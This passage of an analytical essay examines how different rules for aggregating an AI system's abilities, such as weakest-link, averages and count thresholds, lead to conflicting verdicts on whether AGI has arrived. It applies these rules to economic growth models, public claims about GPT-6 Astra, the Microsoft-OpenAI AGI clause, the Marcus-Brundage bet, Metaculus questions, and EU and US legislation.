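The invented systems behave the same way. With p at −2.33 and no cap, the uneven model scores 26.4, below the generalist's 40. Raising its nine better scores without limit would increase its overall score only to 26.8, whereas doubling its lowest score from 10 to 20 would increase the overall score to about 50.

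Jones and Tonetti find the same pattern in the past. If American businesses had stopped giving new tasks to machines in 1950 but had kept improving the machines they had, at least 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. The estimate drops to 57% if σ is 0.1, and it also depends on ChatGPT's judgement of which tasks machines did in each decade, a step Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". If the estimate is roughly right, growth came mainly from machines taking on more tasks rather than getting better at the ones they already did.

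In their preliminary projections from March 2026, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if machines keep improving at the pace typical of business as a whole. If machines improve everywhere as fast as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement over AI and growth to how seriously economists take such bottlenecks. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor gives 13% as the model's fastest growth rate for 2040 but expects at least 30%, believing that automation will come earlier. The last task could be automated early even if σ is low, so someone can accept the weak-link formula and still expect very fast growth.

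Anthropic applied the same formula to tasks within each job, using conversations with Claude from November 2025. With σ at 1, AI would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over a decade. The gain would be 2.2 to 2.6 points with σ at 1.5, but only 0.7 to 0.9 points with σ at 0.5, because the tasks that AI speeds up least would then limit output more. For example, a teacher who plans lessons faster still spends the same hours in the classroom.

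The weakest task may also limit output in AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that research tasks are complements, with σ between 0 and 1. It distinguishes greater efficiency, which gets more research out of the same computers, from greater capability, which shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. When tasks are complements, running more copies of a model doesn't remove the need for a step that the model can't do.

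Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report Anthropic's figures showing that the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. They conclude that automation could overcome hard tasks if it is fast enough, but that researchers lack data on which tasks will stay hard and how much those tasks would slow the rest.

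Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers sooner, because breaking one link can damage the whole chain. For example, someone who uses an AI to attack the financial system may need it to be superhuman only at software.

### With a team or alone

In these models the weakest task limits output, but someone else can take over a task that an AI does badly. A weak ability is harder to hand over because it can affect many tasks. Poor memory, for example, may spoil dozens of them. But if the tasks that need the weak ability are few and separate, people can do them instead.

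*Entrepreneurship* (Lazear, 2003) applies this distinction to careers. In its model, a specialist's income follows the best-domain rule and equals the higher of two skills, because an employer finds other people for the rest. A founder's income follows the weakest-domain rule and equals the lower skill multiplied by λ, the market value of entrepreneurial talent. Someone with test scores of 800 and 400 earns more as a founder only if λ is above 2. Someone with 600 and 600, the same total, earns more as a founder whenever λ is above 1.

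Among graduates of Stanford's business school, the number of different roles a person had held best predicted whether they had founded a business. People who plan to start one may seek varied experience, so this doesn't prove that balance makes founders succeed. Lazear also points out that founders can hire specialists but must know enough to judge them. An AI that delegates its weak steps to other programs needs similar breadth.

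The twenty-step process shows how a person's help can reverse a ranking. In the table, the person does one step at a quality of 0.95, taking over the uneven AI's bad step.

| System | Alone | With a person on one step |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven AI (0.99 on nineteen steps, 0.2 on one) | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| Even AI (0.93 on all twenty) | 0.23 | 0.24 |

It doesn't matter to a drug laboratory that AlphaFold can't write reports, because chemists write them. But on its own, AlphaFold couldn't finish any project that needs a report.

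Help from a machine can also improve the person's own work. In *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), output is the product of the task qualities, and a worker who gives some tasks to a machine has more time for the others. Suppose a worker splits the day equally between two tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of the day spent on it. Output is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If a machine takes over one task at a quality of 0.4, the worker can spend the whole day on the other and raise its quality to 1. Output then rises to 0.4, although the machine is worse at its task than the worker was. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that wages can rise under partial automation, and that indices which average the risk to each task overstate how much labour AI will displace.

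A person can sometimes make up for an AI's weak step without doing that step themselves. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, study work in which every step is necessary and a person checks only the end of a chain of AI steps. In their example, the AI succeeds at three steps with probabilities of 0.95, 0.3 and 0.9, so the whole chain succeeds 26% of the time. Each check takes 4 units of time, so rerunning the chain until it works takes 15.6 units on average. This is the fastest plan, even though the AI does the step it is worst at. Giving each step separately to whichever of the two takes less time, the person or the AI, would take 35.4 units, with the person doing the first two steps.

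The order of the steps matters too. In another example, the firm uses AI for two of four steps if the two easy ones are adjacent, but for none if hard steps separate them. An average over the steps can't show this difference. Demirer and colleagues find a matching pattern in data on real work, where AI does a given kind of step more often when it also does the neighbouring ones. For many occupations, though, they had to use a language model to supply the order of the tasks.

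The saving depends on a person who can recognise failure with little effort. Without the final check, about three in four runs of that chain would deliver faulty work.

Usage data also suggest that human guidance helps. Anthropic found that when a program sent Claude a single request, its success rate fell to 50% on tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. In chats, where people could correct it along the way, the projected rate didn't fall to 50% until about 19 hours. Guidance may not explain the whole gap, because the 19-hour figure is an extrapolation and users chose which tasks to bring. The data predate Claude Opus 4.5.

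A team benefits less from an AI if it can't tell where the AI is weak. Gans shows that a model can be very good on average yet hard to use productively if people can't infer how its reliability varies. An AI that fails predictably at one step is easier to work with than one that fails at a different step each day, even if their average scores are equal.

A buyer whose staff can make up for a system's weak areas can reasonably rank systems with a p near 1, or by their best domain if the system will do only one job. For an AI that must finish long projects by itself, p should be at most 0, and lower if good work on one step can't make up for bad work on another. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous" systems, so under that definition only the scores a system earns without people correcting its work count.

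## Public claims that AGI has arrived and the rules behind them

People who announce that AGI has arrived rarely state their rule for combining a system's abilities. Readers can usually infer it from the evidence, because a claim based on one spectacular success needs a different rule from one based on competence at hundreds of ordinary tasks.

### Claims made before GPT-6 Astra

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University declared in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived. According to Musser, their reason was that the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. That same year, Morris and colleagues rated the same generation of models at the lowest level a general system can have. The two assessments hardly disagree about what the models could do. To reach their conclusion, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig need only a count threshold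 with a long list of tasks and a very low pass mark. The even generalist would meet that threshold with its 40 in every domain, but AlphaFold would still fail.

Agüera y Arcas, whose employer sells language models, now also calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. If he is right, a high score in language is enough because it guarantees the other abilities. GPT-5 is a counterexample, at least when tested without tools, since Hendrycks and colleagues gave it full marks for reading and writing and zero for long-term memory storage. Agüera y Arcas can reply that models use other programs to make up for their weaknesses, but then his claim depends on counting those programs as part of the system.

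The economist Tyler Cowen called OpenAI's o3 model AGI when it came out in April 2025. He told readers of his blog to ask it lots of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. This test averages the model's abilities, weighted by what each person happens to ask. Someone who asks only about facts, texts and mathematics will get a flattering result. For example, GPT-5, which came out a few months later, scores 97% on those three abilities but 57% on all ten.

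In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a *Nature* comment that current language models already have general intelligence. Their standard requires breadth across domains and real depth within them, but not perfection or universal coverage, because no person has those either. Their rule is a count threshold, meaning that a system must do well in enough domains, but they don't state how many. They compare AI with an individual person, not with the best specialist in each field.

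They have a good point about individuals, since few adults are likely to be above the median in every ability. But people's gaps are usually mild, whereas GPT-5 failed every test of remembering something from an earlier session. A count threshold treats a mild gap and a complete failure the same.

### Jensen Huang's two declarations

Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, first declared in March 2026 that AGI had arrived. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that he pointed to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw and imagined agents that design influencers or run online communities by themselves. He also said that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, but not Nvidia.

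This is the best-domain rule applied to attempts as well as abilities, because one success is enough and failures don't count. Suppose 100,000 agents each try to build such a company, and each has a one in 50,000 chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 86%, even though any particular agent is too unreliable to trust with a business. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too readily and lost $62,000 in four months. Under Huang's rule, that failure doesn't count against his claim, but it would lower any average.

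On an earnings call in August, Huang called AGI a senseless milestone and said it had already arrived for certain tasks. AlphaFold would also be AGI by that standard, since it is superhuman at one task, so the word "general" would add nothing.

He made his second declaration on September 6, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, writing on X that AGI had arrived. According to The Free Press Journal, he cited four years of rapid progress in OpenAI's models and credited Nvidia's hardware, with another 400,000 of its processors about to come online. Neither fact is a score in any domain, so no aggregation rule can turn them into a verdict. Fast progress from a low starting point can still leave a system below the human level, and the number of chips measures what went into the model rather than its abilities.

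Huang has a commercial interest because Nvidia makes the chips he praised. Fortune (2026) reports that a cryptocurrency executive called him the "most credible referee", while the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether he had a financial incentive. An incentive doesn't make the claim false, but it is a reason to want evidence from other sources. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that, on the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

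### Three answers from OpenAI

Greg Brockman, president and co-founder of OpenAI, which sells GPT-6 Astra, made his claim at a press briefing on September 3. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he thought people might eventually date the arrival of AGI to "about this model". The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) adds that he left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, then said, "I think we're there."

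His evidence was mostly a list of things Astra can do. In one demonstration it handled several jobs at once, including a legal contract, a 3D game and a tennis booking. According to OpenAI, it can also prepare a draft tax return, design a circuit board's layout and animate the transmission of a car. The list covers several professions, which is better evidence of breadth than one great result. But a company chooses its own demonstrations, so they can't show how often the model fails or what it can't do. Huxiu's commentary points out that OpenAI edited its clips, shortening one operation from 2 minutes and 54 seconds to 15 seconds, which a footnote on the page disclosed.

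Another of OpenAI's examples concerns metacognition, which Morris and colleagues considered making mandatory. Both models were asked to build a job-hunting website for someone changing careers. The previous model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds without asking a question, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to enter. A model that identifies missing information is more useful than one that guesses, but this is a single example chosen by OpenAI.

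Brockman came closer to stating a rule in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, conducted before the launch. He said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". Under this rule, a model counts as AGI when most people think it does, though each person may combine abilities differently.

The vote can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose three people judge the uneven frontier model. One requires an uncapped average of 100, one requires eight domains out of ten at human level, and one requires all ten. The model passes by two votes to one. If the first person switches to the harmonic mean, it fails by two to one. The standard is also likely to rise. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. A survey could test Brockman's prediction, but he didn't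 cite one.

In the same interview, he dismissed as a detail whether a model stores memories inside itself or writes them in a scratchpad. He cares whether the system learns from its user and adapts. Hendrycks and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. A model with GPT-5's scores has a geometric mean of zero because it scores zero for memory storage, but if a file of notes let it pass just one memory test, that mean would rise to about 50.

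When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said the term no longer affected the company's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission-level or spiritual concept. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes a report that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

His colleagues gave different answers within about ten days. According to Huxiu's commentary, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told *TIME* a week earlier that the company was not quite at AGI but by the end of 2026 would have an internal system he would call AGI. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said OpenAI was 80% of the way there. That figure is hard to interpret without a rule for combining abilities, since the uneven model can be anywhere from 10% to 86% of the way to human level depending on the rule.

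Altman has also called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He can think the term useless and still say when he would apply it without contradicting himself, but the public then learns from the date how he uses the word and very little about the system.

*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, defines AGI in four stages and forecasts the first, "competent AGI", for between 2026 and 2030. A competent AGI acts effectively in a specific domain under close supervision, carries out related tasks over several days, recognises gaps in its knowledge but does not reliably fill them, and improves its work through memory and self-criticism. Forrester concludes that this stage has begun.

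These conditions describe how a system works but don't require breadth, so an agent that could do only bookkeeping might qualify. Close supervision also conflicts with OpenAI's charter, which requires high autonomy. A system could therefore meet Forrester's definition of AGI and fall far short of the charter's.

### GPT-6 Astra's scores under each rule

The table lists the results for Astra that AGI Society collected. Most come from OpenAI's own tests.

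| Test | Subject | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 72.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar puzzle games | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Hard questions in many subjects | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Office software | 41.4% |

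Astra is close to perfect if judged by its best result, which is 97.6% with the lower ARC-AGI-3 score and 99.9% with the higher one. Its arithmetic mean is 64.1% or 69.4%, and its geometric mean is 62.2% or 66.5%. Its lowest result is 41.4% in both cases.

The choice of tests matters at least as much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* opens with scores of 98% on FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, which average 99.3%. Brockman told reporters that Astra's ability to control a computer was particularly important, but the two tests closest to that skill, OSWorld and AutomationBench, average 57%.

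These averages don't show how Astra compares with people, because they combine percentages of each test's maximum score. Most adults would score close to zero on FrontierMath's hardest tier, and probably no individual could answer half of Humanity's Last Exam. A score of 57.2% on that exam may therefore be superhuman, while 90% on a test of reading road signs would be worryingly low.

Converting the scores to a scale where the reference human gets 100 requires testing people on the same tasks. If office workers scored 35% on AutomationBench, Astra's 41.4% would convert to 118, and its weakest result would be above human level. If they scored 90%, the same result would convert to 46. The all-domains verdict therefore depends on the human score as well as Astra's.

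ARC-AGI-3 does have a human comparison. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Its baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. Leaving out those who gave up probably makes the baseline harder to beat. Astra still used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the baseline, on average.

However, it did so in the setup that preserved its reasoning between moves, where it always scored at least 96.7%. In the standard setup, where it had only its own notes, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning OpenAI's settings allowed.

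Preserving the model's reasoning makes the comparison with people fairer, because a person playing a game doesn't lose her train of thought after every move. The standard setup gives every company's model the same interface, which makes the comparison between models fairer. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup too, and Astra does not meet that requirement.

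The required success rate also changes the result. Huxiu's commentary reports that Astra can work independently for 12 hours if a 50% success rate is acceptable, but for only 70 minutes, about a tenth as long, if the rate must be 80%.

### The people who say no

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He was confident that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" and Astra can't.

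Walsh's first sentence sets a human-level threshold in every domain, which very few people would pass. His remark about the child also covers every domain but sets a much lower threshold, which most adults would pass. Suppose an eight-year-old scores 30 everywhere. The even generalist passes with its 40s and the uneven model fails because of its 10, so Walsh's test ranks the system that is worse at nine things out of ten higher. Later evidence suggests that models still fall short of the child's level in some domains. In November, Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the best score on Google DeepMind's test of very easy questions, at 92.4%.

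Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticized the definitions instead. She asked which humans an AI must be smarter than, at what, in which environments and with which tools. She also objected that economic value leaves out care, ethical judgement and democratic reasoning. She concluded that Astra hasn't achieved AGI on the public evidence, because no definition or measurement is stable enough to judge it by. That reasoning supports withholding a verdict but doesn't show that Astra falls short, since the lack of a stable standard undermines either answer.

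ARC Prize's denial is more useful because it comes with a definition and a favourable result. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so a system must meet the human standard for learning in every domain. It called Astra's performance a major milestone but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize expects an AGI to succeed at its games, but success is not enough to identify one because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and real life often has neither.

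When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. This counts against the accusation that it is moving the goalposts, which a sceptic might make, especially as it plans new tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. ARC Prize also admits that one of its predictions failed, since it had expected AI to stay less efficient than people at solving unfamiliar games for longer than it did.

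Gary Marcus was more generous about Astra than about Huang. In the Physics Forums discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes his first reaction, in which he accepted reports that Astra was a genuine advance. He also found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra builds symbolic models of its surroundings, an approach he had promoted for nearly a decade. Critics as well as vendors have a stake in these arguments, since critics' reputations and vendors' sales can depend on them. In answering Huang, Marcus cited a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, on which success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Neither Huang nor Brockman offered a numerical threshold of this kind.

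Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness denies that today's models are general for a different reason. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet, and would learn from far less text than people do. This rule requires a system to learn more efficiently than humans, however strong its other abilities are. That makes sense as a research goal, but it is an odd test for human-level AI because a machine that learned as well as a person would fail it.

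### Astra against seventy years of proposed tests

AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, compared Astra with tests proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. It noted that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. Its list includes human intelligence tests, Nilsson's employment test, and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain. It also covers measures of how long an agent can work alone, scientific discovery by robots, and self-driving cars.

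For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the comparison uses evidence from earlier GPT models rather than results for Astra. That is reasonable if a newer model is at least as good as its predecessors at everything, but a new model can lose abilities. Other tests, such as the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, need a body. Requiring success on every proposed test therefore rules out all software, regardless of its cognitive abilities, while requiring success on most of them gives extra weight to any ability that several researchers happened to test.

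AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem within days of the AGI claims, but an internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. Crediting Astra with finding the proof as well as helping to verify it creates a profile that combines the highest score in each domain from all of OpenAI's models, which can pass an all-domains threshold even if no single model does. That profile may be the right one for forecasting what OpenAI could build, but it is the wrong one for deciding whether Astra is AGI.

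### One claim under six kinds of definition

In June 2026, the management researcher J. E. Aguilera Briones published a method for judging claims that AGI has arrived. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* grades a definition of AGI as high, partial or low on five criteria: whether it can be tested, requires breadth, is explicit about autonomy, specifies which people AI is compared with, and keeps its standard stable over time. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who profits from it, who certifies a result, who checks the result from outside and who may change the rules.

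Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones then applied six kinds of AGI definition to the hypothetical claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| What the definition measures | Testable | Broad | Autonomy | Comparison group | Stable | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | It can be |
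| Replacement of paid labour | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undetermined |
| Levels of performance and breadth | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No |
| Profile on human ability tests | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Nothing, because AGI has no single meaning | Low | – | – | – | – | No verdict |

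The claim holds only under the first kind of definition, and only if one accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough. Aguilera Briones attributes its appeal to a switch in the rule applied to the reference human. Hendrycks and colleagues also use "a well-educated adult" as the standard, but they require AI to match that adult across a whole profile of abilities, whereas the claim requires AI only to outperform the adult on many tasks. The claimant has taken the reference human from a threshold that must be met in every domain and attached it to one that counts successes on a list of tasks the claimant chose.

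The diagnosis is useful, but the result is less surprising than it looks in the table. The claim is about performance on tasks, so a definition based on performance was always the most likely to support it. Aguilera Briones also constructed the performance definition as a typical example instead of taking it from a named proponent, and left its comparison group vague, which partly explains the low grades in that row. A careful version, such as the *Nature* comment, might get better grades.

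Aguilera Briones alone selected the definitions, graded them and ran the demonstration, and says that other people still need to apply the method independently. Grouping the definitions differently gave the same mismatch, but Aguilera Briones also did the regrouping.

Some of the evidence is also out of date. The skill-learning verdict relied on a 2025 contest in which the best entry solved 24% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. GPT-5.5 scored 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026, and Astra has since scored close to 100% on the benchmark's interactive successor in one of the two setups. Anyone repeating the assessment would have to grade skill learning again, though ARC Prize, whose tests that verdict relied on, still declines to call Astra AGI.

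### Why the disagreement grows

According to Huxiu's commentary, the range of opinions about Astra shows that AGI hasn't arrived, because the dispute would have ended if a system had really crossed the threshold.

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, has pointed out that definitions of AGI diverge more as AI gets closer to it, which undercuts this argument. A program that scores 10 in every domain meets no sensible definition, and one that scores 200 in every domain meets them all. The uneven model is in between, so it passes under some rules and fails under others.

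People are therefore likely to disagree about whether AGI has arrived once a system meets the most lenient definitions but not the strictest. The disagreement can last for years, because ARC Prize's definition, one of the strictest, covers every skill a human can learn. During that time, Brockman can say that AGI is here while Walsh says that it isn't. A new benchmark score will settle the question only for people who have already said which score they would accept.

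## Contracts, wagers and laws that had to choose a rule

Microsoft and OpenAI needed a rule to decide whether AGI had arrived, because some of Microsoft's rights under their contract would end when it did. People who bet on AGI also need a rule to decide who has won, and legislators need one to decide which systems a law covers.

### The AGI clause

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", according to the announcement quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). Microsoft's commercial rights would end at AGI. OpenAI's charter publicly defined AGI with a count threshold, but didn't specify what "most" work means. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

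A rule based on peak performance would have been useless in this deal, because OpenAI could have declared AGI on the day it signed. Its program OpenAI Five had beaten the world champions at the video game *Dota 2* three months earlier, in April 2019.

In December 2024, The Information reported a more concrete test from a 2023 agreement between the companies. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Huxiu describes this as a second trigger alongside the original one. The companies' public statements of October 2025 and April 2026 don't mention a profit test.

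A profit test is fully compensatory, because it adds up dollars no matter which ability earned them. A program that could only design drugs would pass if it earned enough. The result also depends on competition, so the same system could count as AGI in one market and not in another. Suppose a system does work worth $300 billion to customers and costs $50 billion to run. A company with no rivals might keep much of the $250 billion difference, but several rivals with equally good systems would push the price towards $50 billion and leave almost no profit.

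The test makes more sense as a payment rule. It let Microsoft keep its rights until OpenAI could earn the investors their full return, which protected the investors from an early declaration of AGI.

Microsoft (2025) announced a new agreement in October 2025 that required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft (2026) announced new terms the following April. The table compares the two sets of terms.

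| Right or payment | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | Ended immediately |
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

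The 2025 procedure required both OpenAI and the panel to decide that AGI had arrived, which made a false verdict less likely and a missed arrival more likely than if OpenAI had decided alone. Suppose OpenAI had a 20% chance of wrongly declaring AGI, and the panel had a 10% chance of confirming a wrong declaration. The chance of a false verdict would fall from 20% to 2%. But if AGI had arrived and each had an 80% chance of recognising it, the chance that its arrival would go unrecognised would rise from 20% to 36%.

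The panel also reduced a conflict of interest, because an early verdict would benefit OpenAI by ending its payments and a late one would benefit Microsoft. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares a definition written by someone who profits from the verdict with a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. Still, the October announcement didn't explain how the experts should weigh a strong ability against a weak one, so they might have disagreed for the same reasons other people do. The companies chose something easier to measure for one provision, under which limits on computing power would apply to the models if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI declared it.

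In February 2026 the companies announced that the contractual definition and the process hadn't changed. In April they agreed that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The April announcement doesn't mention AGI, and Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) concluded that the clause was gone. Brockman's remark in September that the term no longer affected the agreement supports that conclusion.

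Dates and a cap leave much less to dispute, because an accountant can check them. But the contract no longer changes if AGI arrives. If OpenAI builds it in 2027, Microsoft will keep its licence for about five more years. The original clause was meant to prevent this, although the October 2025 terms already allowed it for models and products.

### Eight tasks out of ten

In December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

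- follow a new film and answer questions about its plot and characters
- do the same with a new novel
- write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
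- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
- translate any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check

If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000. On money alone, Brundage should accept those terms only if he thinks he has more than a 91% chance of winning.

This is a count threshold, but the choice of tasks makes it stricter than it looks. A system can fail only two of the ten tasks, and three of them require prize-winning work with little or no human help. An AI that does the other seven therefore still needs at least one of these three. The test requires both breadth and exceptional performance in at least one area, a combination few people have. The judges could credit AlphaFold with one task at most, and only if they overlooked the scientists who built and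 used it.

The bet is still open. Several results from 2026 bear on it, including GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar puzzle games and the enormous computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But Levent Alpöge guided the search for that proof, so the judges might decide it involved too much human help. They might also have to decide whether mathematics counts as science. AGI Society distinguishes Astra from OpenAI's stronger internal model, which raises the question of whether one system must do all eight tasks.

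### Two questions on Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus has one question on when the first "weakly general" AI will appear and another about a fully general one. Each question has four tests.

| Weakly general AI | Fully general AI |
|---|---|
| Pass a text-only Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Score 90% on questions about what a pronoun refers to | Score at least 75% in every subject of the MMLU knowledge test and 90% on average |
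| Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt |
| Explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from written instructions |

A single system must pass all four, and it must be integrated enough to explain its own work. Both questions therefore use an all-domains threshold, with one test for each domain. The MMLU requirement itself combines a minimum with an average, much as Rotterdam's rule for students does.

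Requiring all four tests makes the expected date much later. If each test independently has an 80% chance of being solved by some date, the chance that all four are solved by then is 41%, and the chance that at least three are solved is 82%. Two forecasters who expect the same progress can therefore give very different dates for AGI if one requires three tests and the other requires four.

The weak question was still open in late 2025, although GPT-4 had scored 700 out of 800 in SAT mathematics in 2023, well above the question's guideline of 600. The obstacle was the limit on SAT exams in the training data. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten, and outsiders can't check. The Loebner contest had also ended without ever awarding its silver prize, so there was no official test to enter.

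*Montezuma's Revenge* is also an odd requirement, because a company that sells assistants has little reason to train one on a game from 1984. A delay in meeting it may therefore reflect a lack of interest rather than ability. The 100-hour limit is still a reasonable test of fast learning. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours of play is 21.6 million frames, while Agent57 trained for 78 billion frames to beat people at every Atari game.

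In the full question, the model car test could have the same effect, because a system with no robot to control would fail however well it did on the other three tests. The strict rule guards against a premature verdict, but it also makes the date depend on whichever test is solved last.

### Generality in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose AI model mainly by breadth. The model must display "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This rule in effect counts the tasks a model can do competently, but the Act does not say how many are enough. The threshold is far lower than in most definitions of AGI, and ordinary language models passed it years ago.

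Because "wide range" is vague, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines add a practical test. They presume a model is general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 operations to train it and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. They still exclude a model that meets these conditions but can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, playing chess or modelling the weather. AlphaFold also falls outside the definition, since it generates protein structures and can't do much else.

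A narrow system can still fall under other parts of the Act, depending on its use. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, can count as high-risk even if it can do little else. General models get separate rules because their developers can't foresee every use, and the companies that build products on them need to know how they work. The basic duties are mostly about documentation, so a developer whose model is wrongly classified as general has to do some extra paperwork.

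The Act places stricter duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. These rules work like hurdles in hiring, because a model must be broad before its most advanced abilities matter. A specialist model that was dangerously good at designing viruses would fail the first hurdle, so the systemic-risk duties wouldn't apply to it.

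### The American bill and its precursor traits

The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, has rules for both breadth and single abilities. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published on September 3, 2026, defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a "broad range" of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Under the bill they introduced on September 23, a system must instead beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

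The uneven frontier model, which exceeds people in six of ten domains and matches them in two more, would probably be illegal under both versions. If two of its 200 scores fell to 100, it would still match or exceed people in eight domains but exceed them in only four, so only the September 3 wording would cover it. The second version is very close to OpenAI's definition of AGI. Systems that OpenAI's charter calls AGI could therefore count as superintelligence under the bill long before they met the standard of Genewein and colleagues, who compare superintelligence with tens of thousands of experts.

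Both versions also ban any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, however narrow its other abilities are.

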